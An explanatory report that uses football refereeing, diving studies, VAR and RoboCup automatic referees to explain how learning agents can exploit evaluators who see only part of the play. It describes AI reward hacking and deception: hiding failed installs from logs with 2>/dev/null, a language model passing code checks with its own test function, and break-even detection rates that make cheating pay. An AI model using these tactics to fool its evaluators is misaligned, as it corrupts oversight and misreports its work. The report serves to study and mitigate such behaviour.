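# Learning agents and referees who see only part of the play

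## What a referee can miss, and when missing it rewards the player

Reinforcement learning is a way of training computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in a setting such as a game, a robot's workspace or a user's computer, and receives numbers, called rewards, that grade the results. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which gives each available action a probability in every situation. Training adjusts the policy in small steps, so that actions followed by high reward become more likely and those followed by low reward become less likely. Engineers choose what to reward but don't specify how to play, and training finds behaviour that earns the reward.

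The evaluator scores the agent's attempts, as a referee does in a game. For chess, a few lines of code are enough. When no formula captures the quality of the work, engineers ask people to grade the attempts, or train a second model on those grades to replace the people. Training uses only the score, so it reinforces two attempts with the same score equally, however much they differed in ways the evaluator didn't see. An agent that botches a job out of the evaluator's sight and gets full marks is therefore reinforced as strongly as if it had done the job properly.

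Human football has had this difficulty for as long as it has had referees, and its best-known case is a goal.

### One goal, two scores

In the 1986 World Cup quarter-final between Argentina and England, Diego Maradona outjumped the England goalkeeper, Peter Shilton, and punched the ball into the net. The referee, Ali Bin Nasser, says in AFP's *Referee who missed Hand of God hails genius Maradona* (2020), "I didn't see the hand, but I had a doubt." Reuters' *Bulgarian linesman who failed to notice Maradona's 'Hand of God' goal dies* reports that television pictures show Bin Nasser running slowly backwards and looking at the linesman, Bogdan Dochev, who did not raise his flag. The goal stood, and Argentina won 2-1.

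Those two officials had only a partial observation, meaning the part of the play on which an evaluator's decision rests. For other evaluators it might be one camera view, a few frames of video, a log file or a final answer. Replays later showed the hand, but Bin Nasser could not watch one before deciding. In FIFA's *The legendary goal consigned to history*, Maradona conceded that the goal would not have stood with video technology. Video review lets referees use more of the play, but not all of it. Under IFAB's *Football Rules*, the simplified laws from the body that writes them, a video assistant may check goals, penalties, red cards, cases of mistaken identity and, if the competition so chooses, corner kicks. The referee must therefore judge an ordinary midfield foul without the footage, even if six cameras recorded it.

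If a goal is worth 1 and anything else 0, someone who saw everything would give the punch 0, because a goal scored directly with the hand doesn't count. That 0 is the attempt's true return. Its observed return is 1, the value the officials gave it.

Chance affects every attempt a policy produces, so theorists average over many attempts. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) write J for a policy's average true return and J_obs for its average return as estimated by the evaluator. In their model, the evaluator sees an observation, forms a belief about what probably happened, and credits the attempt with its expected return under that belief. If a goal is worth 1 when headed and 0 when handled, an evaluator 70% sure of a header would credit 0.7. Football doesn't award fractions of a goal, so the goal counted in full despite Bin Nasser's doubt.

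The difference J_obs − J is the evaluation error. The term comes from *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which calls the underlying condition "evaluation-side partial observability". The qualifier is needed because partial observability in most writing on robots concerns what the agent's own sensors miss, whereas here the agent may see the whole pitch while the evaluator does not. The evaluation error for the 1986 punch was 1. The error can also be negative. If a referee wrongly disallows a fair goal, the true return is 1 and the observed return is 0, so the error is −1.

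Suppose a forward repeatedly faces the same high ball. A policy of heading it scores a fair goal one time in ten, so J and J_obs are both 0.1. A policy of punching it puts the ball in the net every time, but none of these goals is legal, so J is 0. The officials miss the handball seven times in ten and disallow the other goals, so J_obs is 0.7. Training on the officials' decisions would therefore produce a forward who punches the ball, even though heading it has the higher true return.

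Evaluation error harms training when it depends on what the agent does. J_obs is J plus the error, so an error of the same size for every policy would not change their ranking. But if the error varies with the agent's behaviour, the agent can score higher either by playing better or by being misjudged more favourably, and the training procedure cannot distinguish between the two. Lang and colleagues proved a theorem about which faults must result.

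### Faking, hiding and blocking the view

An agent can raise the evaluation error in ways that differ in what happens to the evidence.

Feigning produces the signs of an event that did not happen. A dive in football is an example. Law 12, in The FA's *Laws of the Game & FA Rules*, requires referees to caution a player who tries to fool them, for instance by faking an injury or pretending to have been fouled. IFAB's simplified text also covers a player who is pushed in the chest but clutches their face. Football law calls this "simulation", but this report uses "feigning" because most experiments on the subject run in computer simulations. An early machine example is a simulated robot hand whose movements human evaluators misread in 2017.

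Concealment keeps an event that happened out of the observation. In Lang and colleagues' simplest example, an agent installs software on a user's machine, and the evaluator sees only a log of what the commands print. The agent can add 2>/dev/null to a command, which discards error messages. If the installation then fails, the log doesn't show the failure, and an evaluator who assumes that no error means success prefers that log to one that shows the error. Concealment requires the agent to act, but a referee can also miss something by chance. Maradona also told FIFA that he had used a hand to clear a ball off the line against the Soviet Union in 1990, which the referee happened not to see. A miss like that is luck unless the player has learned where the referee isn't looking and handles the ball there.

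Sensor blocking is a form of concealment in which the agent changes what the evaluator's camera or log can record. Football adopted a rule against it in 2026. In February, during a Champions League match, Real Madrid's Vinícius Júnior accused Benfica's Gianluca Prestianni of making a racially charged insult with his mouth covered, as Associated Press' *Red cards can be given to players who cover their mouths* (2026) recounts. Prestianni denied it. UEFA, the European governing body, could not prove the racial insult, according to Africanews' *FIFA introduces two new red card rules at World Cup* (2026), and instead imposed a six-match ban, with three matches deferred, for a homophobic slur that Prestianni admitted. On 28 April IFAB (2026) approved a red card, at the competition organiser's discretion, for any player who covers their mouth in a confrontation with an opponent. The referee can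 now penalise the visible act of covering the mouth without establishing what the player said.

None of this applies to feints. A forward who pretends to shoot and then passes also creates a false belief, but in a defender rather than in the referee who awards goals. If the ball goes in, the goal is real, so J and J_obs agree and the evaluation error is 0. An agent that learns to feint has learned a real football skill. IFAB accordingly allows feinting in open play and at free kicks, goal kicks and corners. The exception is the penalty kick, where a player who feints at the end of the run-up gets a yellow card because the feint is unfair to the goalkeeper, not because it misleads the referee.

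Here, "deceive" means to behave in a way that systematically produces false beliefs. Unlike in ordinary speech, it doesn't imply a wish to mislead. This follows Park and colleagues (2023), who in *AI Deception* count an AI system as deceptive when it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth, whether or not it has the goal of causing them. Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, took a similar definition from the study of animal signals and added the condition that the signal must benefit the sender, so an untrue signal that brings no benefit is an error. Biologists have to infer benefit from evolutionary fitness, which is hard to measure, but the engineers who train an agent set its objective and can check whether a false belief raised the score. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in another survey called *AI Deception*,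 also define the term by its effects. Other researchers hold that deception requires intention, but engineers can check the effect on the score without settling that dispute.

### The break-even rule

Whether an unseen offence pays depends on how often it stays unseen and on what happens when it does not. Let g be what the offence is worth if the referee misses it, and p the probability that the referee detects it. On detection the player loses the gain and pays a further cost c, such as a card. The offence then brings in g with probability 1 − p and loses c with probability p, so on average it yields

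(1 − p)g − pc.

This is above zero when g > p(g + c), that is, when

p < g/(g + c).

The reasoning is from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an economist's account in which people offend when the expected benefit exceeds what they could get by using their time and resources in other ways. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) contains the formula, written in terms of the chance of escaping detection, in a model of a state deciding whether to break an arms-control treaty under inspection.

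If g = c = 1, the threshold is 1/2, so the player loses on average when the referee catches more than half the offences. At a 40% detection rate, the player gains an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per offence. If c = 0, a detected offence is only cancelled. The threshold is then g/g = 1, and the player gains on average at any detection rate below 100%. Diving therefore still brings a small average gain when a referee spots 99 dives in 100 and waves play on each time. This is why a disallowed goal is a weak deterrent by itself, and why the laws add a caution for handling the ball in an attempt to score.

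Avenhaus also applies the reasoning to ticket inspection in Munich. A passenger who dodges the fare saves it if nobody checks and pays a fine if somebody does, so dodging saves money on average when the probability of a check is below the fare divided by the fine. This is the same rule, with g as the fare and c as the fine less the fare, because an honest passenger would have paid the fare anyway. If the fine is twenty times the fare, a dodger breaks even on average when one passenger in twenty is checked.

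The fare example shows that gains and losses count relative to honest play, which the formula alone doesn't make clear. The forward who could head the ball for an average of 0.1 gains only 0.9 from an undetected punch and, with a card worth 1, loses 1.1 from a detected one. This lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.45. For a forward certain to score fairly it would drop to 0, so cheating is most tempting when honest play is least likely to succeed. False alarms raise the threshold, because the risk of being punished while innocent makes honest play less attractive. In Avenhaus's model, with g = c = 1, if one honest player in five is falsely accused and loses 0.5 as a result, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.55.

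All this describes a player who calculates. A learning agent need not calculate, since training strengthens whatever has scored well, but it may reach the same result. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does not state the rule, but it reports figures that can be compared with it. A language model was trained on programming problems with a simple check, which it could pass by supplying its own testing function. A stricter referee ran a full set of tests on a third of the passing answers. A pass scored 3.5, an honest failure 0.5 and a detected cheat −2.5. Measured from the honest failure, g and c are both 3, so the threshold is 0.5, and the audit rate of 0.33 falls short of it. Training should therefore increase cheating, and it did. About 24% of attempts were cheats when the audits began. After 30 to 40 steps of training with answers picked for audit at random, the share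 was between 46% and 56% across three runs.

Li and colleagues got a very different result with the same penalty and audit fraction when they changed how they chose answers to audit. Their training method generates a group of 16 answers to each problem and scores each answer against the other 15, so a cheat that passes where nearly all the others fail is reinforced most strongly. They audited whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest passes. Cheating fell to near zero within about ten steps in all three runs, with about half as many audits. An average detection rate can therefore mislead, because the rate that matters is p in the situations where the offence is rewarded most. The penalty also mattered. When a detected cheat received only the score of an honest failure (c = 0), auditing the groups with the fewest passes worked no better than auditing groups at random.

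If the referee cannot look more often, raising c also lowers the threshold in the formula. Li and colleagues tried something close to this on an arithmetic task where a pass earned 1.2 and an honest failure 0.2. They audited 28% of passes at random, and one of their designs gave each detected cheat −5.94. With those rewards, g is 1 and c is about 6.1, so the threshold falls to roughly 0.14, half the audit rate. The training method rescales scores within each group, so this calculation is only a guide, but cheating did fall. On problems held back from training, however, these models scored 6 to 12 percentage points lower than models trained with the targeted audits. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the randomness of the corrections, since cheats that the audit happened to pick received a very large penalty while identical ones beside them received none.

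## Diving before human referees

The break-even rule predicts that dives should be common where a player gains most from a free kick and loses least from a failed dive, even though no player calculates a threshold before diving. Biologists use similar reasoning to explain why animals mostly signal honestly. David, Condon and colleagues (2011), in *Receivers Limit the Prevalence of Deception in Humans*, tested it by counting dives in professional football matches.

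They started from signalling theory, which deals with a signaller, a receiver who acts on the signal, and a conflict of interest between the two. A harmless fly striped like a wasp gains when a bird leaves it alone, and the bird loses a meal. If false signals benefit signallers, receivers should stop trusting signals, so theorists need to explain why they don't. The most widely accepted explanation is that signals are hard to produce, as when only a strong animal can manage a loud roar. That doesn't help with diving, because falling over is easy. In more recent models, the harm to the signaller comes later, from the receiver's response, and signals stay honest as long as the signaller can lose more by deceit than it can gain.

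Receivers can affect that balance by punishing deceivers and by learning to tell false signals from true ones. They get more practice as fakes spread, so a fake should work best while it is rare (biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection). Receivers should also detect fakes more easily when they are close to the signaller. David and colleagues tested each of these ideas, treating the diver as a mimic and the referee as the receiver.

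### Sixty matches

A single observer watched ten televised matches from each of six leagues, using replays, slow motion and several camera angles, and classified the falls. A fall counted as a dive if the player went down on purpose after little or no contact, imitating the effect of a tackle. It counted as a tackle if contact by an opponent brought the player down, fairly or unfairly. The analysis left out players who merely slipped or tripped. Of the 2,803 falls, 169 (6%) were dives. An average match had about three dives and 44 tackles.

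Referees gave a free kick for about 33% of dives and 45% of tackles. Only the first figure is an error rate. A free kick for a dive is always a mistake, but many tackles are legal, so a referee may well be right to let play continue.

The method assumes that an observer can see what a player intended. Morris and Lewis (2010) had given this some support in *Tackling diving*, where viewers agreed about which players were trying to deceive and their judgements matched the players' actual intentions. David and colleagues' observer also reclassified ten falls from every match and reached the same verdict 99.8% of the time. That shows consistency, but a second coder would have been a better check, because an observer inclined to see dives whenever an attacker falls near goal would see them again on a second viewing.

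The predictions about stakes held. Allowing for the size of each zone, players dived about twice as often in the opponents' penalty area as in any part of their own half. A successful dive in the opponents' area brings a penalty. Near a player's own goal, a failed dive can leave an opponent with the ball and a chance to score, which hurts the player's team even if the referee shows no card. Dives were also most common when the scores were level, less common when the player's team was losing, and rarest when it was winning. This fits how much a goal is worth in each case, but the dives were counted per match, not per minute at each score, and David and colleagues acknowledge that teams may simply spend more time level.

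Players did not seem to weigh their chance of success, since they dived more near the attacking goal, where referees rewarded a smaller share of dives. Diving there could still be worthwhile. Players score about 80% of penalties, according to figures in *A Preliminary Analysis of the Importance of Distance, Angle, and Insight* (Johansen and Erikstad, 2021), so a dive that wins a penalty only one time in ten is worth 0.08 of a goal on average.

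The prediction that punishment deters diving went untested, because referees punished none of the 169 dives. They gave free kicks against seven players who fell, and yellow cards to two, but the observer had classed all of these falls as genuine tackles. Divers in these matches therefore risked only setbacks in play, such as losing the ball.

Dives worked more often where they were common, contrary to the prediction about rarity. This is partly because a match with more dives offers more of them to reward. But the share of dives that earned a free kick also rose, with a rank correlation of 0.37 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Across leagues the correlation was 1, so ranking the six by how often players dived gave the same order as ranking them by how often referees were fooled.

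David and colleagues found that diving was more frequent in leagues where it succeeded more often. Players could be repeating what referees reward, or players in some leagues may be better at diving and therefore do it more. With six leagues and no intervention, the study could not separate these explanations or rule out differences in refereeing culture.

The results for the referee's distance were mixed. Nobody recorded where the referee stood, so David and colleagues assumed a position near the middle of the pitch and treated the two penalty areas as farthest away. In the middle zones, referees rewarded a significantly smaller share of dives than of tackles, as the theory predicts. Farther out, the difference was not significant. But referees also rewarded fewer falls of every kind in the penalty areas, and David and colleagues note that referees may be hesitant to make a decision that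 could settle the match. Players did not dive significantly more or less where the referee was assumed to be far away. The University of Queensland (2011) announced the study as evidence that people deceive most when the risk of detection is low. That claim fits the comparison between leagues but not the comparison between zones.

### Telling a dive from a foul

In a laboratory test, unlike in a match, researchers can establish the right answer in advance. In Renden and colleagues' *Foul or dive?* (2012), 31 Dutch referees watched clips of ambiguous incidents and said which were fouls and which were dives. They were right 72.2% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Skilled players did equally well, at 72.0%, while fans who used wheelchairs, and so had little experience of playing, scored 61.1% and novices 57.4%.

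van Biemen, Koedijker and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Blurred Perceptual Training on the Decision Making*, used the same clips, which came from the 2006 World Cup, with 22 professional and semi-professional referees. Half of the clips showed fouls, and the referees had three seconds to answer after each one. Before any training they averaged 76% to 77%. The "right" answers in both experiments came from a panel of two experienced referees, so the scores strictly measure agreement with that panel.

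An accuracy of 75% is a poor basis for punishing players when dives are rare. In a match with three dives and 44 tackles, a referee with that accuracy would recognise about two of the dives and mistake 11 of the tackles for dives. If every apparent dive earned a yellow card, more than four in five cards would go to players who had not dived. Most falls are probably easier to judge than the test clips, so a real referee would do better. Still, the calculation suggests why referees might let play go on when they suspect a dive, which spares an innocent player a card but barely punishes a diver.

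Some evidence can help referees recognise a dive. Van Biemen and colleagues list the signs that Morris and Lewis identified: arms thrown up and back with the chest out and knees bent, a delay between contact and fall, a reaction too strong for the contact, and holding a part of the body the opponent did not touch. Divers may exaggerate because the referee is often far away and has to notice the fall. If so, the exaggeration that makes the fall noticeable also makes the dive easier to recognise.

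These signs are in the movement of the body, so van Biemen and colleagues tried training referees on blurred video, which removes surface detail but keeps the movement. Eleven referees judged 70 blurred clips of fouls, and another 11 judged the same clips unblurred. Afterwards, accuracy on new, unblurred clips rose by 3.9 percentage points in the group trained on blurred video and fell by 4.5 in the other group. The result is promising, but the experiment was very small. The difference between the groups was statistically significant on a one-sided test, but neither group's own change was, and van Biemen and colleagues think the second group's decline was probably due to chance.

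What a referee can see matters at least as much as training. Johansen and Erikstad examined 42 possible penalties from a season of Norway's top division. Match referees were correct in 83% of cases from under 10 metres, 64% from 10 to 20 metres and 50% from farther away. They were correct in 86% of cases when their view was unobstructed and 27% when it was badly obstructed. The study included only incidents where four other referees agreed that the decision was clearly right or clearly wrong, so these percentages are useful for comparing positions but are not error rates for ordinary matches. Eleven of the 14 wrong decisions were penalties that the referee failed to give. Of the earlier studies that Johansen and Erikstad review, one found that distance had no effect and another found the fewest errors at 11 to 15 metres. Their own figures suggest that being close helps partly because closer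 referees tend to have a clearer view, which David and colleagues' pitch zones could not capture.

Referees' accuracy also depends on the kind of offence. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Visual search behavior and decision-making in expert and less-experienced football referees*, showed 30 Chinese referees three kinds of incident and gave them four possible decisions for each. When players were contesting the ball, national-level referees were right 50% of the time and less experienced ones 47%. Both groups scored 100% on handball. The handball clips may have been unusually easy, since the 154 referees in *Penalty kick or not?* agreed with UEFA's guidelines on only 84% of handball incidents.

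Asking the player doesn't help the referee much either. In *Testing the Effects of a Preceding Self-Control Task on Decision-Making*, Englert, Dziuba and Schweizer (2021) had 27 students watch players tell a referee who had last touched the ball. Only three of the students had refereeing experience. On a ten-point scale of truthfulness, the students rated true statements 5.83 on average and lies 5.32.

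### More officials and more cameras

A league can add a second referee to catch offences that the first one misses, but it is hard to tell whether this reduces cheating, because the records contain only the offences that officials call. Janhuba and Čechová (2017), in *Criminals on the Field*, distinguish a monitoring effect, in which officials catch more of the offences, from a deterrence effect, in which players commit fewer. The first raises the number of calls and the second lowers it. Suppose players commit 50 offences and the referee calls 40% of them, which makes 20 calls. If a second referee raises detection to 60% and players respond by cutting their offences to 40, the officials make 24 calls, so the recorded count rises even though players commit fewer offences.

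A fall in calls after officials start to watch more closely is therefore stronger evidence for deterrence than a rise is against it. Robert McCormick and Robert Tollison reported such a fall in 1984, finding that fewer fouls were called in college basketball after a third official was added. Hutchinson and Yates (2007), in *Crime on the Court*, traced the published result to a coding mistake. McCormick and Tollison (2007), in *Crime on the Court, Another Look*, replied with corrected results, which Janhuba and Čechová accept as still favouring deterrence.

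The National Hockey League (NHL) came closer to a proper experiment in the 1998–99 season, when it randomly varied whether a game had one referee or two. Only referees can call penalties in ice hockey (Allen, 2002), so a second one might have deterred offences. Levitt (2002), in *Testing the Economic Model of Crime*, found little evidence that players offended less with two referees. He also found that the second referee barely changed the probability of punishment, so the experiment hardly tested deterrence. Heckelman and Yates (2003), in *And a Hockey Game Broke Out*, studied the following season, when the league again used both arrangements. They found that two referees enforced the rules more, yet players did not commit significantly fewer offences. One explanation they offer is that players break the rules on impulse.

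Teams may respond to monitoring even when players do not. Stake and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Play Nice*, found no change in individual NHL players' behaviour as monitoring increased, but found that teams changed the kinds of player they used. Enforcement by officials reduced the need for "goons", the players who punished opponents' offences themselves, and goons' salaries fell.

In 2010 American football's National Football League moved one official from behind the defence to behind the offence for his own safety, which changed only his viewpoint and not the number of officials. Kitchens (2014), in *Identifying Changes In The Spatial Distribution Of Crime*, estimates that calls for holding by the offence rose by about 20%. Janhuba and Čechová report that calls against the offence as a whole rose by 14% while those against the defence fell by 17%. The simplest reading is that officials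 call what they can see, and the move exposed some fouls and hid others.

Janhuba and Čechová's own study is about college football, which added an eighth official in stages between 2013 and 2015. The new official stood behind the offence, and calls against the offence in that area increased. Janhuba and Čechová found signs of deterrence only for fouls with severe penalties and, more tentatively, among teams of fairly high ability.

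Video assistant referees (VAR) add much more to what officials can see. In trials covering 804 matches, they raised the accuracy of reviewable decisions from 93% to 98.9%, according to *Implementation of the Video Assistant Referee (VAR) as a Career Change-Event*. The effect on players is less clear. The same article describes an analysis of 1,024 Italian and German matches in which fouls and yellow cards fell after VAR was introduced, but penalties and red cards did not change significantly. *Does video assistant referee technology change the magnitude and direction* reports that fouls fell from 15.63 to 12.80 per match, with no significant change in cards or penalties. *The influence of the video assistant referee* also reports fewer fouls at the Africa Cup of Nations.

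Better detection cannot directly account for these declines, because the video assistant doesn't review ordinary fouls. Players may have become more careful, but the statistics count only the fouls that referees call, and referees may have started calling fewer. Comparisons of earlier and later seasons also include the effects of whatever else changed in between.

*When technology meets judgment* deals with that last problem by comparing changes in England's Premier League, which adopted VAR, with changes over the same period in the Championship, the division below. Relative to the Championship, the Premier League gained about seven penalties and seven red cards per 100 matches. Video assistants can review both, so the increases seem to reflect more detection, though there may also have been some deterrence. Yellow cards rose as well, but the two leagues' earlier trends were too different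 for a firm conclusion. Card counts also depend on how the referee reacts to being corrected, and *Football referees issue more yellow cards following VAR interventions* (2024) reports the effect its title describes.

*The Dark Art of Diving and VAR*, published by the sports website SportsLens, reports about 25 yellow cards for diving per Premier League season in the 2010s, but only two in more than 200 matches after 8 March 2020. At the old rate, 200 matches would have produced about 13. SportsLens suggests that either VAR deters divers or referees now leave doubtful cases to the video assistant.

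Cards are a poor measure of diving in any case. If Premier League players dived three times a match, as players did in David and colleagues' sample, they dived over 1,100 times in a season of 380 matches, and referees showed 25 cards for it. The number of cards could fall almost to zero while players dived just as often.

David Elleray, technical director of IFAB, told the Jersey Evening Post that there was evidence of a significant reduction in diving in the penalty area (*David Elleray sees fairer football with VAR*). A reduction is most plausible there because a video assistant can overturn a penalty won by a clear dive, whereas a player who dives in midfield still has to fool only the officials on the pitch. If players respond to the risk of detection, VAR should reduce diving in the penalty area more than elsewhere, and may even move some of it outside the area. The whistle and card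 counts above cannot settle this, but researchers could test it by counting dives from footage, zone by zone, in seasons before and after VAR.

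## Robot and simulated football: what automatic referees see

Video review shows human referees more of the play, but a referee in a computer simulation can have access to all of it, because the program that runs the match already stores every player's position and speed and calculates which players collide. Programmers call this stored description the state.

A human referee who didn't see the contact may infer it from the fall, and a player who dives exploits that inference. An automatic referee that reads the simulator's state can check whether two players touched, so a player who falls untouched gains nothing, and training has no successful dives to reinforce. But such a referee applies only the tests its programmers wrote. They may have left out an offence, made a mistake in the code or decided that the referee should miss some fouls. RoboCup, an international robotics competition with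 several football leagues, has had examples of each.

### A referee that tosses a coin

In RoboCup's 2D simulation league, the players are discs on a flat pitch, and a separate program controls each one. *Soccer Server* (2024), the manual for the software that runs the matches, explains that in each tenth-of-a-second cycle the server moves the players and the ball, resolves collisions, and then runs the automatic referee on the result. A player's commands include turning, dashing, kicking and tackling, but none makes the player fall over.

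Version 14 of the server introduced fouls for dangerous tackling. According to its release notes, *NEWS*, the player with the ball must be between the tackler and the ball, facing away from the tackler, and dashing. If all three conditions hold, the referee calls the foul with probability foul_detect_probability, which is 0.5 unless the organisers change it.

The parameter therefore controls how many real fouls the referee misses. It can't create a false call, because the referee considers this foul only when someone has tackled. A player could come closest to diving by shielding the ball with its back to an opponent who is about to tackle, so that the tackle meets the test. But that tackle would be a foul under the server's rules, so the call would be correct.

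Version 14 also let players foul on purpose, by adding the word "true" to the tackle command. The automatic referee therefore receives the player's intent with the command, which a human referee would have to guess. An ordinary tackle leaves the tackler unable to move for ten cycles, or one second, whether or not it succeeds. After a successful intentional foul, the fouler can still move, and the opponent is left lying on the ground for half a second. The referee again detects the foul with probability 0.5. If it does, the other team gets a free kick, and the fouler gets a yellow card if the foul also met the conditions for a dangerous tackle. After a second yellow card, the server disconnects the player.

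At a detection rate of 0.5, the break-even rule reduces to g > c, so a foul benefits the player on average when the gain from an undetected foul exceeds the loss from a detected one. A free kick roughly restores the position before the foul, and a first yellow card has no immediate effect, so c is probably small at first. A player who keeps committing dangerous fouls gets away with an average of one before the first card and a total of two before the second. The developers noticed this problem and wrote in the notes for version 15 that, under the old model, "players can perform an intentional foul safely if they have no yellow card".

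To fix this, they added another parameter, red_card_probability, which sets the chance that a detected intentional foul brings an immediate red card. In their example it is 0.01, which at a detection rate of 0.5 produces one red card per 200 fouls. Ignoring the other harms, c is then a hundredth of the harm a sending-off does to the team. Fouling would still benefit the team unless losing a player were more than 100 times as bad as an undetected foul is good. The default value is 0, which leaves the old incentive in place.

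By default, every player faces the same detection rate in every part of the pitch. Training against this referee could therefore teach a team to foul more, but not to foul where detection is less likely. The random audits in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* work similarly, and cheating on programming problems increased under them. The release notes show only that a programmer could use the tactic, not that any team learned it by training.

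### Limbs that pass through each other

The players in RoboCup's 3D simulation league are humanoid robots with jointed limbs, so they can fall. Under the rules of RoboCup (2017), the automatic referee calls a foul when a player runs into an opponent from behind or moves into the path of a faster opponent, if this trips, blocks or slows the opponent, or makes the opponent change direction. The referee averages a player's velocity over the last three time steps. The organisers reduced this from five because the longer average gave players less time to slow down before a collision.

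Under this wording, a foul depends partly on what happens to the opponent, so a robot might win a foul by diving after a harmless bump, if the referee's code tests for the fall. But the adjustments RoboCup listed for 2017 concern the players' velocities, which suggests that a staged fall would make little difference.

The 2017 rules also list faults in the referee's code that caused mistakes even though it had access to the full state. It did not always detect when a player taking a kick touched the ball twice, because a programmer had made a wrong assumption about memory addresses. If two players entered their own penalty area together and put the team one over the limit, it penalised both.

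In RoboCup (2019), the simulator's physics engine, which works out how bodies move and collide, did not check for collisions between parts of the same robot. A robot's arm or leg could pass through its own body, which according to the organisers had led to "lots of unnatural movements" in the preceding years. The organisers added a detector for these overlaps to the automatic referee. It ignores overlaps of up to 0.04 metres, to avoid false alarms, and freezes the joints involved for one second if the overlap is larger. It then can't freeze the same joints again for two seconds, so even if a robot overlapped constantly, those joints would be frozen only about a third of the time. To give teams another reason to avoid these fouls, RoboCup ran a side competition that ranked teams on how few they committed per match.

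The robots had not misled the referee, because the positions of their limbs were in the state all along. No code compared those positions. RoboCup's description does not show whether engineers designed the movements by hand or an automatic search found them because they worked.

The 2019 rules also introduced a free kick against teams whose players, without playing the ball, crouch with splayed legs where opponents may trip over them. RoboCup left this decision to a human referee, who is an organiser or a volunteer from a team not involved in the match. A program could measure the angle of the legs, but the offence requires the player to be crouching on purpose, and the 3D simulator has no equivalent of the 2D server's declared foul. RoboCup aimed the rule at teams that "use" such players, which suggests that people chose the tactic but doesn't rule out that the players learned it in training.

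RoboCup (2025) kept the self-collision detector at the same tolerance and still left handball and deliberate obstruction to the human referee. Holding the ball, however, has a measurable definition. A player is holding the ball if the ball is within 12 centimetres of the player and no opponent is closer to it. With an opponent within 50 metres, an outfield player commits a foul by holding the ball for five seconds or moving it a metre. A program can apply these limits consistently, but a team can also work out exactly how far it can go without committing a foul.

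### Football environments built for training

A RoboCup team can write its players' behaviour by hand, train it or combine the two. Researchers at Google and DeepMind built football environments for reinforcement learning, so players in them learn more of their behaviour.

In Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), *Google Research Football*, the simulator applies the rules, including those on fouls, cards, handballs, offsides and penalties. The basic reward is +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. An optional extra reward adds 0.1 the first time the team has the ball in each of ten zones approaching the opponents' goal. Both rewards come from the simulator's record of the match, so an agent can't earn them by only appearing to score or advance. The agent can run in eight directions, pass, shoot, sprint, dribble, slide and take a few other actions, but it has no action for diving.

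Policies did learn to exploit one action. An agent normally controls one player at a time, while a simple built-in program runs the teammates. Kurach and colleagues tried an action that let the agent switch to a different player in defence. Policies tended to use it to hand control back to the built-in program, so the researchers removed it. The score was still correct, because any goal that the exploit prevented really was prevented. The researchers wanted the policy to do the defending, but the reward didn't depend on who did it.

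DeepMind's humanoid football has no referee awarding free kicks. Haarnoja and colleagues (2024), in *Learning agile soccer skills for a bipedal robot with deep reinforcement learning*, trained small robots in simulation to play one against one, then transferred the policies to real robots. The reward combined goals with other quantities calculated from the simulator's state, including penalties for moving towards a nearby opponent, to discourage fouls, and for being on the ground. A robot that threw itself down would therefore lose reward without gaining a free kick.

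### Deceiving an opponent

Agents in simulated games have learned to mislead each other. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave and colleagues (2020) used two-player games between simulated humanoids, including one where a runner has to get past a blocker. They kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it. The new blocker often won without touching the runner. It fell to the ground in a strange posture, and the runner lost its balance because its training had not prepared it for such an opponent. When the researchers hid the blocker's movements from the runner, the trick largely stopped working.

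Like a feint, the fall affects the opponent and not the scoring, though a spectator might mistake it for a dive because the player benefits from falling.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Induced Commitment in Learning-Based Robotic Penalty Kicks*, found something closer to a footballer's feint. A humanoid robot took penalties against a four-legged robot goalkeeper. The keeper received a reward of 5 for stopping the ball and −5 for conceding, the kicker received the reverse, and neither received a reward for deception. Both learned in simulation by playing against policies from a shared pool. The keeper also had an estimator, fixed during this training, that predicted which side the shot would go to.

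Predictions of the side made half a second before the kick were about 92% accurate. The kicker could still change sides until about 0.29 seconds before the kick, so for about a fifth of a second a good prediction could become wrong. In one trial with real robots, the kicker changed direction late and the keeper went the wrong way. In another, the keeper anticipated the final direction and saved the shot.

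The kicker's feints are harder to count. It changed its intended target an average of 4.7 times per attempt in one training run and 28.9 times in another with faster shots. These are changes in its commands, which its body doesn't always follow, so many of them may have been invisible to the keeper.

Geng and colleagues' mathematics explains why training might produce feints without a reward for them. Suppose that, on either side, the keeper saves 80% of shots when it goes the right way and 20% when it goes the wrong way. The kicker then gains nothing directly by favouring one side. But the keeper saves 74% of shots if the estimator is right 90% of the time, and 56% if the estimator is right 60% of the time, so the kicker can improve only by making the estimator wrong more often. This argument requires the keeper to be about equally good on both sides. The measured values were 59% and 46%,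 but the difference is too uncertain to show whether the keeper meets this condition.

In the penalty game, the reward depends on where the ball actually went, so the kicker has to fool the keeper. If a referee's judgement determined the reward, an agent would have the same incentive to fool the referee.

The keeper's results also suggest a way to resist this. A keeper that committed to its first prediction chose the correct side in 37% of attempts, which is worse than guessing between two sides, and saved 24% of shots. Geng and colleagues then replaced the estimator with one trained using DAgger, a method that adds examples from the system's own play to its training data. Accuracy rose to 72% and saves to 47%. Letting the first keeper wait before committing raised its accuracy to 73%, but it still saved only 25% of shots. It probably had too little time left to reach the ball, which isn't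 a problem for a referee watching a replay.

Waiting did help in a separate test against a hand-scripted feint. A keeper that waited saved 74% of shots, while one that followed its early prediction saved 50%. A defence that works against a scripted feint may therefore do little against an opponent that has learned its own.

### Could an agent learn to dive?

None of these works reports an agent that learned to feign a foul. This is only weak evidence that agents can't learn to, because most of the environments make feigning impossible or pointless. Players in the 2D server and Google's simulator have no command for a dive, and DeepMind's robots can't win a free kick.

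In SoccerFun, a football simulator for which programmers write the players' decision rules, a player can choose to dive (a *Schwalbe*, in German football slang) or pretend to be hurt. The simulator's referee, Ivanov, uses a list of the players' actions that labels dives as dives. Outside the penalty area, it gives a dive a punishment score of 4 if an opponent and the ball are both close, and 1 if neither is.

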